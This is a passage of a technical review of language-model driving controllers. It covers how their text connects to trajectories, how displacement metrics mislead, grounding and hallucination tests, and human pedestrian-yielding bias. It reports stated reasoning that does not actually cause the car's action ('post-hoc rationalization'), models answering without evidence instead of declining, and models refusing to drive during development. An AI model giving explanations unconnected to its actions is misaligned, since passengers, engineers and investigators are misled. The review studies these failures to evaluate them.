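# Reliability of language-model driving controllers: inherited bias, hallucination, and whether the reasoning matches the action

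## How a language model is connected to a car's steering and brakes

A self-driving car has to turn camera images into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers long split that job into modules. One located the other road users, another predicted where they would go, a third planned a path and a controller followed it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes two weaknesses of this arrangement. Hand-written rules between the modules fail in unusual scenes, and an error in the first module carries through to the last. End-to-end systems replaced the modules with one neural network that learns from recordings of human driving to map images to a path. This removed the hand-written rules, but it also left nobody able to tell why the car did what it did, and these networks still do badly in situations that the recordings seldom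 contain.

Developers turned to language models hoping to fix both problems. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Its training covers far more than driving, so it may recognise a mattress on the motorway even if no driving recording contains one. It can also write out reasons that a person can check. A VLM extended to output driving actions is a vision-language-action model (VLA). The action is usually a trajectory, a series of future positions, or waypoints, over the next few seconds. The text the model writes about the scene and its decision is its stated reasoning, which many papers call a chain of thought.

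Hu and colleagues write the general design as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of camera images, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's own recent speed and position (the ego history). F is the vision-language model (VLM), and H turns its output into an action, a. Developers fine-tune an existing general model by training it further on recorded drives.

Training the model to reason also requires written examples of reasoning, which human drivers don't produce as they drive. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a larger model to write about 53,000 examples for *AutoVLA*, and gave that model the human driver's actual manoeuvre as a hint to reduce nonsensical answers. But the resulting text explains an action someone had already taken, so a model trained on it can learn to justify a given action well without learning to use that reasoning to choose what to do.

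There is some evidence that the language helps. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), in which the chip maker NVIDIA introduced its driving model, compares small models on difficult recorded scenes. Counting the best of six attempts, the version trained to output only trajectories missed the human driver's path by an average of 0.994 metres over six seconds, while the version trained to write reasons first missed by 0.868 metres. On more ordinary scenes the gain was about 5%. These averages show that training on written reasons improves the paths, but not that a particular written reason shaped the path produced with it.

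Developers have connected a language model's text to a car's trajectory in several ways. Whether a false sentence in that text can affect the trajectory, and what damage it can do, depends on the method they used.

### A general model that issues the commands

The simplest connection uses a model with no driving-specific training. In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) put four general-purpose models in control of a real 2022 Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot. Each model could request a camera frame, brake, or send a motion command. A motion command contained a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of at most 3.5 metres per second, a duration, and a short written reason. A modified version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, converted the numbers into wheel and pedal movements within fixed limits. A human sat behind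 the wheel with a foot over the brake.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and finished it on its second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% on its third attempt. xAI's Grok 4.6 never got past 11%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got past 6%. Astra took 4 minutes 44 seconds to reach the finish zone; a person would need well under a minute. Each model had only one independent trial, with up to three attempts in the same conversation, so their ranking means little. The scores also depend on how far the car may stray from the centreline. Reducing the limit from four metres to three lowers Astra's first score from 49% to 17%.

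Delay was part of the problem. The car kept rolling under its last command while the model worked out the next one, and the median wait before a new command ran from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 for Fable. By the time Astra's commands took effect, the car had typically travelled about four metres since the image on which they rested. But eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn for a different reason: the models misread which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. (During development, some models refused to drive at all under certain descriptions of the task.)

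The written reason went only to a log. It also comes last in the list of arguments, so a model that fills them in order has chosen the steering before it writes the reason. A false reason cannot steer the car directly, but it can stay in the conversation and affect later commands. In the final command of its second attempt, Sol explained that the car was centred between green cones on the left and red ones on the right. The car then drove over the cone line. In its review afterwards, Sol attributed the error to the assumption that colour marked the side of the lane. It began the third attempt with a better explanation, which stated that colour was irrelevant, but it then sent two commands to go straight and the car ended up in the same place.

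### A trajectory written after the reasoning

Early driving systems built on language models wrote the car's path as ordinary text. GPT-Driver (2023) treated planning as a text-generation task, and EMMA (2024) used Google's Gemini to write out waypoints. Both are now outdated, and their format had the known defect that a model writing coordinates as digits can produce a path no car could follow.

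AutoVLA keeps the single stream of output but replaces the digits. Its developers sorted recorded driving into 2,048 short movements, each a small change in position and heading, and added one new token per movement to the vocabulary of a three-billion-parameter VLM. (A token is the unit, often a piece of a word, in which a language model reads and writes.) Given images from three cameras, an instruction and the ego history, the model writes its reasoning and then a sequence of movement tokens, which a lookup table converts into a trajectory. It picks each movement token aᵢ according to a probability of the form

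p(aᵢ | reasoning, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, images, instruction, ego history).

The model generates each movement token based partly on the reasoning it has already written, so a false sentence can change the trajectory. If the model writes that a red light is green, those words become part of the input for every later movement token. The model also uses the camera images and the car's past motion, however, and training may have taught it to rely on those and ignore the reasoning. Because the movement tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, a false sentence cannot make the trajectory jump sideways, but it can still produce a smooth, feasible trajectory through a red light.

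AutoVLA also has a fast mode for simple scenes, in which it outputs a fixed phrase instead of reasoning, followed directly by the movement tokens. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards good outputs, partly to make the model reason less where reasoning adds nothing. An assessor can therefore check the model's stated reasoning only in scenes where it produced some.

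Some later designs change either the action output or the reasoning. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) produces all the steps of the action at once instead of token by token, which is faster. *GRAVA* (2026) keeps the single stream but adds image coordinates and physical quantities to the reasoning, on the grounds that the reasoning of existing models is often "weakly grounded in physical scene evidence". A statement about a pedestrian is at least easier to check when it includes a box marking the pedestrian's position in the image.

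### A decoder that works from the model's internal state

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of open driving models, divides the work between two networks. A VLM takes in the images and ego history and writes its stated reasoning. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion process behind image generators. It starts from random numbers in place of a plan: 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second. Then it cleans them up in ten steps, each of the form

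a(t + 0.1) = a(t) + 0.1 · v(a(t), o, Reason),

where a(t) is the plan at stage t of the clean-up, o is the images and ego history, Reason is the stated reasoning, and v is a correction that the network has learned to compute. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the finished accelerations and curvatures into waypoints.

The action expert receives the VLM's key-value cache rather than the text of its reasoning. The cache holds the intermediate numbers the VLM stored for each piece of each image, for the past positions, and for each word it wrote. A false sentence can therefore affect how the car drives. If the VLM writes that the crossing is empty when a pedestrian is in it, the cache contains the numbers for both that statement and the image of the pedestrian, and the architecture does not determine which has more influence.

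Readers of Alpamayo results need to know which version was tested. The model in the R1 paper went through a reinforcement-learning stage that rewarded, among other things, trajectories that matched the text. NVIDIA later renamed R1 "Alpamayo 1", but the card for the released weights, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), does not mention that stage. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview last updated in August 2026, applies the label "reinforcement-learning post-trained" to the successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The overview also treats the paper's model and the released weights as the same model, which could lead readers to credit the released weights with the paper's 37% gain in consistency between reasoning and action. Researchers who later tested the released weights describe them as lacking the reinforcement-learning stage, and that is the safer assumption.

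The differences go further than training:

| | Model in the R1 paper | Alpamayo 1 (released December 2025) | Alpamayo 1.5 (March 2026) | Alpamayo 2 Super (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Backbone (the VLM) | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner |
| Size in parameters | 0.5 to 7 billion | About 10 billion | About 10 billion | 34 billion |
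| Cameras | Two, facing forward | Four | Four by default | All-round view |

Anyone looking for inherited bias needs to know which general model the backbone came from. The Alpamayo 1 card traces it only as far as Cosmos-Reason, which is NVIDIA's own name. *Alpamayo R1 10B Text Only*, a third party's upload of just the language part, stores those weights in the format of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which suggests, but does not prove, a Qwen ancestor. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists Cosmos-Reason2 as the backbone for the 1.5 release.

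NVIDIA describes these models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". The R1 paper reports road tests with a delay of 99 milliseconds, but carmakers are meant to train a smaller student model on the teacher's outputs and put the student in the vehicle. Tests of the teacher are therefore indirect evidence of how the student drives.

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the link between text and trajectory much narrower. Its language model answers a series of questions about the scene, the recent past and the right action, then produces one special planning token. The planner receives only the numbers that represent this token from the language model. It maps them to a compressed description of a trajectory, which it expands into waypoints. Since the token comes after the answers, a false answer can influence it. But the token also draws directly on the scene, so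 the path can be correct when an answer is false, or wrong when the answers are correct. Because one token holds limited detail, the text may give a cyclist's exact position while the planner receives little more than an inclination to slow down. An assessor cannot tell from the text how much of it reached the planner.

### An explanation beside the planner, or advice to it

In some systems, the planner that produces the trajectory receives no input from the stated reasoning. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by researchers at NVIDIA, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this danger "post-hoc rationalization", meaning that the text looks like reasoning although a separate planner or action head produced the action. The text in such a system can't affect the car's path, so a true sentence offers no protection, but a false one can still mislead a passenger, engineer or accident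 investigator who reads it, or any software that monitors the car through its text. The missing link is easy to overlook because the text and the path both start from the same images and will often match.

OmniDrive is hard to classify. It compresses the camera images into a small set of scene features and passes them to a language model. Fu and colleagues describe it as writing its trajectory as text, much as EMMA does, and by that description it has no separate planner. Even then, the explanation can affect the path only if it is part of the input when the model produces the waypoints. If a system asks for the explanation in one query and the trajectory in another, and the second query doesn't include the first answer, a false explanation has no more effect on the path than it would with a separate planner.

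DriveVLM and Senna keep a conventional fast planner and add a slower language model to guide it. In DriveVLM, the language model proposes a coarse trajectory at a low rate, and an end-to-end driving network refines it. Tang and colleagues report that DriveVLM's average error on a standard set of recordings was 0.40 metres with the language model alone and 0.31 metres with the fast network added. Senna's language model passes only a named manoeuvre, such as a left turn, to the network that plans the motion.

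In this design, a false statement from the language model does harm only if it changes the advice sent to the planner. If Senna's model hallucinates a parked lorry but still recommends going straight, the planner receives no mention of the lorry. If the hallucination changes the recommendation to a lane change, the planner starts to plan one, though it also receives its own information about the road and may moderate or reject the manoeuvre. Advice that was correct when written can also become wrong while it is still in use, because the fast planner acts many times between messages.

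### Scoring a trajectory

Most published results compare the model's trajectory with the path that a human driver took in a recording. Displacement error is the distance in metres between the two. The average over all waypoints is the ADE (average displacement error) and the distance at the last waypoint is the FDE (final displacement error). Suppose a driver slows for a pedestrian and stops 10 metres ahead of the starting point, one metre short of a crossing. Two models predict paths along the same line:

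| Time | Human driver | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 4 m | 0 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 7 m | 7.5 m | 0.5 m | 5 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | 10 m | 1 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 2.5 m | 6 m | 4 m |

Path A has an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.0 metre and a final displacement error (FDE) of 2.5 metres. Path B has an ADE of 2.5 metres and an FDE of 4 metres. A is clearly better by both measures, but it drives onto the crossing, while B stops early and delays the car behind.

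The metric NVIDIA usually reports, minADE₆, is even more lenient. The model generates six trajectories, and only the one closest to the human driver's is scored. A model that generated A, B and four worse trajectories would score 1.0 metre, whichever of the six the car followed.

Scoring of this kind is open-loop, meaning the model's output has no effect on what happens next. In the example, the next frame comes from the recording, in which the car is standing at 10 metres, so path A's overrun does not affect it. In closed-loop testing, the car follows the model's output. The next image would show the view from the crossing, and the model would have to continue from there, so small errors can accumulate. A model can also score well in open-loop testing by using only the car's present speed, which predicts much of its motion over the next few seconds. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier end-to-end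 systems on this ground and report that ORION completed 54.6% of its simulated test routes in closed-loop testing.

Closed-loop simulation also has limitations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters than a trajectory-only baseline, in 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each. The other road users in those scenarios replayed their recorded movements, so a pedestrian could not step back from a car that came too close. The researchers also excluded any event in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable beyond that distance.

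Open-loop and closed-loop scores can change by very different amounts. From Alpamayo 1 to 1.5, NVIDIA's published open-loop error (minADE₆) fell by a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.916 metres, while its closed-loop score nearly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.37. The R1 paper defines the closed-loop score as the average distance in kilometres between mishaps. The open-loop figures for different generations may come from different test sets, because the Alpamayo 1 card lists 937 samples and the overview lists 1,434 for the latest model.

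### Four properties to test

None of these scores measures whether the text is right. If a car's language model writes "a pedestrian is crossing from the left, so I am stopping", four separate things about that sentence could be right or wrong.

Suppose a language-model driving controller plans a trajectory and writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian crossing from the left. The sentence is true if there is a pedestrian and she is crossing from the left. If nobody is there, the sentence is a hallucination, and if the text leaves out a second pedestrian, that is an omission. Fairness concerns whether the system would describe and treat a child or a wheelchair user in the same spot as it treats her. The sentence agrees with the trajectory if the waypoints come to a halt. To test whether the trajectory depends on the sentence, someone replaces the sentence with "the crossing is clear", leaves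 the images alone, and checks whether the trajectory changes.

A system can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. If a car brakes because its text mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, the action agrees with the text and depends on it, but the text is false. A car can also describe a real pedestrian correctly, announce a stop and then stop, but have based the decision on its own falling speed. The text is then true and agrees with the action, but didn't influence it. A car may also produce the same text about an adult and a child but leave less room for the child.

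The architecture rules out any influence of the text on the driving in only one of the four designs, where the planner receives nothing from the text. In AutoVLA's slow mode, Alpamayo and ORION, the text could affect the driving, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

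## Testing whether the model describes the road in front of it

A driving model can write a sensible sentence about a road without using the camera images. "Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead" is good advice on most streets, and a model could learn to write it from enough text about driving. So before checking whether the model's answers are true, an assessor should test whether they depend on what the images show. Researchers call this dependence visual grounding.

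### Taking the images away

The simplest test is to replace the images with black ones, ask the same questions and compare the answers. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 12 VLMs, two of them specialised in driving. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames in 17 settings: normal images, no images, and 15 kinds of damage such as snow or a failed camera. But the frames show only 200 moments, taken from DriveLM, an existing set of questions about recorded city driving. The researchers asked 1,261 questions about the undamaged images, and the other 19,237 concern damaged copies.

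One group of questions asked how an object near the car was moving and offered three answers, so guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% with normal images. Seven of the models beat guessing:

| Model | Normal images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
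| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four did about as well with black images as with real ones. The wording of the question helped them because it specified the camera and the object's position in the frame, which allow a decent guess at how the object is moving. On open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without any image.

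None of the 12 models is current, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation. The explanation for why nobody had noticed the problem is less dated, because it concerns the test questions and the scoring.

In the original DriveLM data, the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next move was "Going Straight". A program that gave this answer every time would beat many real models, and fine-tuning on such data rewards a model for learning to do the same. Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to even out the answers. On the balanced questions, which had four options, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with normal images, which is what guessing would give. (They also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, so comparisons between it and the other models are a little unfair to the others.)

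Free-text answers need a different scoring method, and the usual ones were poor. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. DriveLM's own fine-tuned model scored far higher than the others on ROUGE-L, but lower than GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when a language model scored the answers. Fine-tuning had mostly taught it the format of the reference answers.

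Using a language model to score answers has its own weaknesses. DriveBench used GPT-3.5, which scored the answers without access to the images. In one example, it gave the same answer 86 points out of 100 when it had only a rubric and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when a description of the objects was added. In a scene with missing frames, LLaVA-NeXT received 58 points despite listing objects that were not visible in any image, only two fewer than GPT-4o, which listed only visible objects.

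### When a blank-image test misleads

A large drop in score does not prove that a model was using the images, either. de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, worked with general VLMs that chose actions such as "slow" or "left" in simple simulators. They started from the obvious measure:

image dependence = 1 − (share of cases in which the real and the blank image lead to the same action).

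One model scored 0.77 for dependence on the image, but when the researchers sent it the same real image twice, it chose a different action 79% of the time. Removing the image therefore changed nothing beyond the usual noise. Without the repeat run, an assessor would have passed this model.

Refusals cause a different mistake. Another model gave an unreadable answer to 54 of 144 blank images and to one of 144 real ones. Its outputs clearly changed, but the decisions it did give were unrelated to whether the image was blank. Something similar may explain why two models in the DriveBench table fell below the guessing rate with black images, because declining to answer scores zero even though it is the right response to a black image.

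A more demanding test is to mirror the picture left to right, which should change "steer left" to "steer right". The best of six newer models made that swap correctly in 13.4% of the cases that required it. An ordinary image-processing program made it every time and also measured the gap to the car ahead to within nine centimetres, so the pictures contained the information.

Driving results would not have exposed the failure. A policy of always choosing "slow" crashed in 3.1% of simulated runs, while a scripted controller that knew where every car was crashed in 37.5%. De Curtò and colleagues admit that the script was weak. Still, one VLM chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of twelve runs, so anyone who read only the crash rate would think it drove competently. The tests used schematic views from above, so the percentages are weak evidence about a car with real cameras,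 but the same controls can be used to test one.

### Whether the trajectory needs the camera

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to the trajectories of Impromptu-VLA, a three-billion-parameter model that receives one front-camera image and a text giving the car's speed and its motion over the past three seconds. On recorded drives, removing the image raised the average displacement error by 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. The car's recent motion served as a shortcut because it predicts most of the path without any view of the scene.

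The effect was larger in closed-loop simulation, where the safety score fell by 14.6% in scenarios designed to end in a crash unless the car reacts. In one scenario, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image but kept driving towards it without the image.

Closed-loop testing gives only weak evidence of how much the model relies on sight. The model collided in 76.6% of scenarios with its camera working and 79.3% without it, so its driving was already too poor for losing the camera to make it much worse. The effects of some other image changes also make no sense as measures of vision. Shrinking the images by 90% and enlarging them again cut the score by 31.5%, twice as much as removing them. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised the score by 8%, perhaps because the scrambled input made the car drive more cautiously.

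One small model also can't represent all VLAs. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) hid different inputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and concluded that the images and the ego history dominate its trajectory. This is evidence against the idea that driving models in general ignore their cameras, but it reports the influence of the images together with that of the history, which is the source of the shortcut.

### Questions that the images cannot answer

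Sharp camera images that lack necessary information are more common on the road than black ones, which are rare. A single frame, for example, can't show whether the car at the kerb has started to pull out.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, wrote 20,151 questions, each in two versions. The first version includes all the views and moments needed to answer the question. The second leaves out something essential, such as the earlier frames or a second camera, without blurring or covering anything. The model passes only if it answers the first and declines to answer the second.

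The best of five untrained models, Gemma-4-12B, answered 67.3% of the first versions correctly but passed only 44.4% of the pairs. When the evidence was missing, the five models still answered between 30% and 71% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about motion, where Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% correctly when it had the evidence but passed only 1% of the pairs, so it almost never declined when it should have.

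For 52% of the motion questions, Qwen3-VL-8B drew correct boxes around every object the question depended on. A correct box around a car shows only that the model found the car, though an assessor may also take it as support for the sentence "the car is stationary".

Fine-tuning Gemma-4-12B on such pairs cut its share of unsupported answers from 30.4% to 0.4%, and the model then passed 81% of the pairs. The test scenes were new to the model, but the questions came from the same recordings project and followed the same templates as the training questions. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to decline a familiar kind of question. A driving controller must also do more than decline, because it still has to choose what the car does in the next second.

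### The same question, asked again

A model that bases its answer on the images should give the same answer when only the form of the question changes. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, shuffled the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. They define the flip rate as the share of shuffles after which the model's preferred answer changes. If a model first picks "cyclist", then picks it again after four of five shuffles but picks "car" after the fifth, its flip rate for that question is 20%.

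They also counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every round. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% on a single attempt to 66.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 79.1% to 69.1%, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 55.1% to 33.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model whose answers vary at random will also get some rounds wrong. To measure how much of the drop comes from the order of the options, the assessor also has to repeat the question unchanged, as de Curtò and colleagues did with their images.

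Driving models show the same instability in their stated reasoning. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo 1 three times on each of 100 real recorded clips, changing only the random seed. The model's explanations differed between runs on 88 of the clips. Some of these differences may be only in wording, but the explanation someone reads after an incident might have been different in another run.

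A model can pass a consistency test with useless answers. In DriveBench, LLaVA-1.5 would pass because it answered "Going ahead" whatever kind of damage the images had.

### Counting false and missing objects

An answer that depends on the images can still be false, so the next step is to compare the text with the scene, object by object, and look for both missed and invented objects. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that models shown clips of unusual hazards often missed the hazard. They also invented road users when they could have answered that nothing was wrong, and described some collisions as near misses.

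*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) lists three kinds of error, which are objects the model reported that were not there, objects it left out and objects it miscounted. For each image, the researchers divided the number of errors by the number of objects that appeared in the model's list, the true list or both. They call all three kinds of error hallucinations, so their ratio also counts omissions.

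Mayumu and colleagues use a similar measure, entity fidelity, for the stated reasoning of a driving model:

entity fidelity = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ R|

M is the set of objects mentioned in the text, S is the set of objects in the scene, and R is the subset of S close enough to matter. The numerator counts the objects the text correctly mentions, and the denominator counts all the objects it mentions or should have mentioned.

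Suppose the text mentions a car ahead and a traffic cone, while the actual scene contains the car and a pedestrian about to cross, but no cone. Only the car appears in both the text and the scene, so the numerator is 1. The car, the cone and the pedestrian each appear in at least one of them, so the denominator is 3 and the score is 1/3.

The trouble is that opposite errors cost the same:

| Text names | Scene contains | Score | If the car acts on the text |
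|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, pedestrian | Car ahead | 1/2 | It brakes for nobody |
| Car ahead | Car ahead, pedestrian | 1/2 | It may hit the pedestrian |

Mayumu and colleagues chose the formula because it penalises both inventing objects and overlooking them, which is reasonable for a summary. But an improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 could mean that a model invents fewer pedestrians while overlooking more of them. An assessor needs separate counts of the two errors for each type of object.

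### Objects and traffic lights in a simulator

Counting omissions requires a decision about which objects matter. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, avoided most of that difficulty by building scenes with exactly one critical object. They used CARLA, an open driving simulator, with clear weather and no other traffic. The object was a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 each drove every scenario three times. (Both this study and Mayumu's call the released Alpamayo 1 weights "Alpamayo R1".)

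Three language models then decided by majority vote whether each piece of stated reasoning mentioned the object, whether it invented anything, and what colour it gave for a traffic light. Unlike the marker in DriveBench, these models received the true type and position of the object from the simulator. A person independently labelled 200 samples and almost always agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.949 for every label.

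The hallucination rates, as a share of the moments at which the model wrote its reasoning, include these:

| Scenario | Distance to object | ORION | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | Over 20 m | 71.8% | 20.8% | 19.4% |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 10–20 m | 59.8% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | Under 10 m | 49.6% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
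| Pedestrian crossing | 10–20 m | 55.2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 10–20 m | 39.4% | 39.7% | 11.7% |
| Red traffic light | 10–20 m | 1.6% | 18.1% | 10.7% |

ORION was much worse around pedestrians, where it mostly invented vehicles. Its true rates are even higher, because it so regularly reported a nonexistent car 30 metres ahead that the researchers treated this as a known fault and left it out of the count. Including it raises the rate for crossing pedestrians to about 84%. The exclusion helps researchers see the other errors, but anyone judging whether to trust the text should count this one too.

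The last two rows show that Alpamayo was not always better. Beside the stopped car, it often named the right object but invented an action for it, such as "a white sedan is overtaking in the left lane". A method that only matches lists of objects, such as entity fidelity, would mark that sentence as correct.

A reader can detect some of ORION's errors without seeing the scene. In a manual check of 126 sets of its answers, 14.3% contained contradictions, so at least one statement in each of those sets must have been false. The rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2%.

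For traffic lights, the share of mentions and the accuracy of those mentions have to be read together. The last column below multiplies the two, which gives roughly how often the model mentioned a red light and got its colour right:

| Model and distance | Mentioned the red light | Colour right, if mentioned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, 10–20 m | 100% | 80.7% | 81% |
| ORION, under 10 m | 85.5% | 54.0% | 46% |
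| Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m | 50.8% | 84.1% | 43% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m | 88.5% | 87.3% | 77% |

ORION looks better between 10 and 20 metres, where Alpamayo 1.5 often doesn't mention the light. But closer in, where the car must stop, ORION described the red light as green in nearly half of its mentions. Alpamayo 1 had trouble with green lights instead, giving the right colour in only 40.9% of its mentions between 10 and 20 metres.

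The two models are hard to compare because ORION made its errors in CARLA, the simulator that supplied its training data, while Alpamayo was trained on real roads. CARLA's images are therefore out of distribution for Alpamayo, meaning unlike its training data. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it did not finish the route in any of its four attempts. These runs illustrate how phantom objects can disrupt driving, but they are a poor estimate of how often Alpamayo would report them on a real street.

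### Unmentioned pedestrians on real roads

Mayumu's 100 clips come from NVIDIA's own collection of real drives, which should suit Alpamayo 1 much better than a simulator. Of the 300 runs, 282 had labelled obstacles nearby, and the average entity fidelity across them was 35.3%. (The paper's headline figure of 42.5% averages this with a separate score for whether the action agreed with the text.)

The model scored 35.3%, and most of the lost score must come from things its text left out, because the researchers found only 25 hallucinations, a rate of 8.9%. When the text mentioned a vehicle ahead, there was one 98.1% of the time, and mentions of crossing traffic were right 75.4% of the time.

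Among the model's omissions, Mayumu and colleagues stress pedestrians. In 94 cases, the labels showed a pedestrian nearby but the text mentioned none. The paper's summary describes this as a third of the scenes where pedestrians were relevant, but 94 is a third of all 282 runs. Since each clip was run three times, the 94 cases could come from as few as 32 clips.

Mayumu and colleagues call these cases a safety blind spot, which assumes that the model failed to detect any pedestrian it did not mention. That assumption is doubtful because they define "nearby" as up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which includes someone at a bus stop the car has already passed. Alpamayo also explains its decision in a single sentence. If the car ahead brakes and there are three people on the pavement, "slow down for the vehicle ahead" is a true and sufficient reason, but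 the method records a missed pedestrian and halves the score. The object-listing study was fairer because its instructions specified which objects to list and excluded people on pavements.

*VLADriveBench* contains direct evidence that Alpamayo can leave out things it has detected. When the stopped car was in the next lane, Alpamayo 1 mentioned it at 98.6% of moments from more than 20 metres away, but at only 56.9% from between 10 and 20 metres. The model is unlikely to have stopped detecting a car it was approaching. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues think it stopped mentioning the car because the car was no longer relevant to the decision.

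When a pedestrian was in the car's own lane, 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian at only 25.4% of moments, and both Alpamayo models left the pedestrian out about a quarter of the time. Nothing else in those scenes could have been a better reason to slow down, so a more important hazard can't explain the omissions.

Even then, a model that doesn't mention a pedestrian may still have detected one. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that earlier tests could not distinguish a hazard missing from the model's internal state from one that was present there but didn't affect the action. These failures would need different fixes, because better vision doesn't help a model that already registers the pedestrian and drives on.

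An assessor can narrow this down by asking the model directly whether anyone is in or near the lane, or by editing the pedestrian out of the images and seeing whether the trajectory changes. For the 94 cases, the assessor would first go back to the recordings and separate the people who were in the car's path, or about to enter it, from those on the pavement or behind the car. That would probably remove many of the 94. It could also add some, because the researchers searched the text for keywords by category, so a sentence about one pedestrian passes the check even if it leaves out a second who is closer to the car.

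## Testing for biases inherited from general-purpose models

A driving model can describe a pedestrian correctly and still be less likely to stop for her than for someone else. General-purpose models are trained on human writing and photographs, which contain prejudice as well as knowledge, and a controller built on such a model may inherit both. To test for this, an assessor changes only who the pedestrian is and checks whether the controller's decision changes.

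### How human drivers treat people at crossings

The best-known evidence of human bias comes from a study in Portland, Oregon, *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014). Three Black and three White men, all in their twenties and identically dressed, waited at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights until a driver gave way. Over 88 usable trials, the Black men waited 9.79 seconds on average, 32% longer than the White men, who waited 7.40. About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped (an average of 2.02 against 0.98). But the first car to arrive stopped in 48.8% of trials with Black men and 55.6% of trials with White men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

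The statistical analysis treats the 88 crossings as independent, but only three men represented each race, so one man's manner at the kerb could account for part of the result. The experiment measured drivers' courtesy, because Oregon law requires them to stop only once the pedestrian has stepped into the road.

A larger follow-up, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017), tested another Portland crossing before and after the city painted it, and found a different pattern. On the painted crosswalk, the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, and for 61% of women and 51% of men. The longer wait did not reappear, because every group waited about eight or nine seconds. But when drivers stopped for Black men, they stopped past the stop line 71% of the time, compared with 48% for White men. At the unpainted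 crossing, a driver stopped in only 18.8% of trials, too few to show much difference between groups.

Two experiments in Las Vegas also had mixed results. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) tested one Black and one White woman, and found that at a crosswalk in a high-income area, more cars drove through while the Black woman was already in the road than while the White woman was. In *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians* (2020), Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues found that 31% of cars yielded to White pedestrians and 25% to others, but they reported the car's price as the significant predictor, with the odds of yielding falling by 3% for every extra $1,000.

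American drivers probably yield somewhat less to Black pedestrians and to men, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Drivers seem to yield more to disabled pedestrians. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which drivers yielded more often to people carrying a cane.

### Changing only the pedestrian

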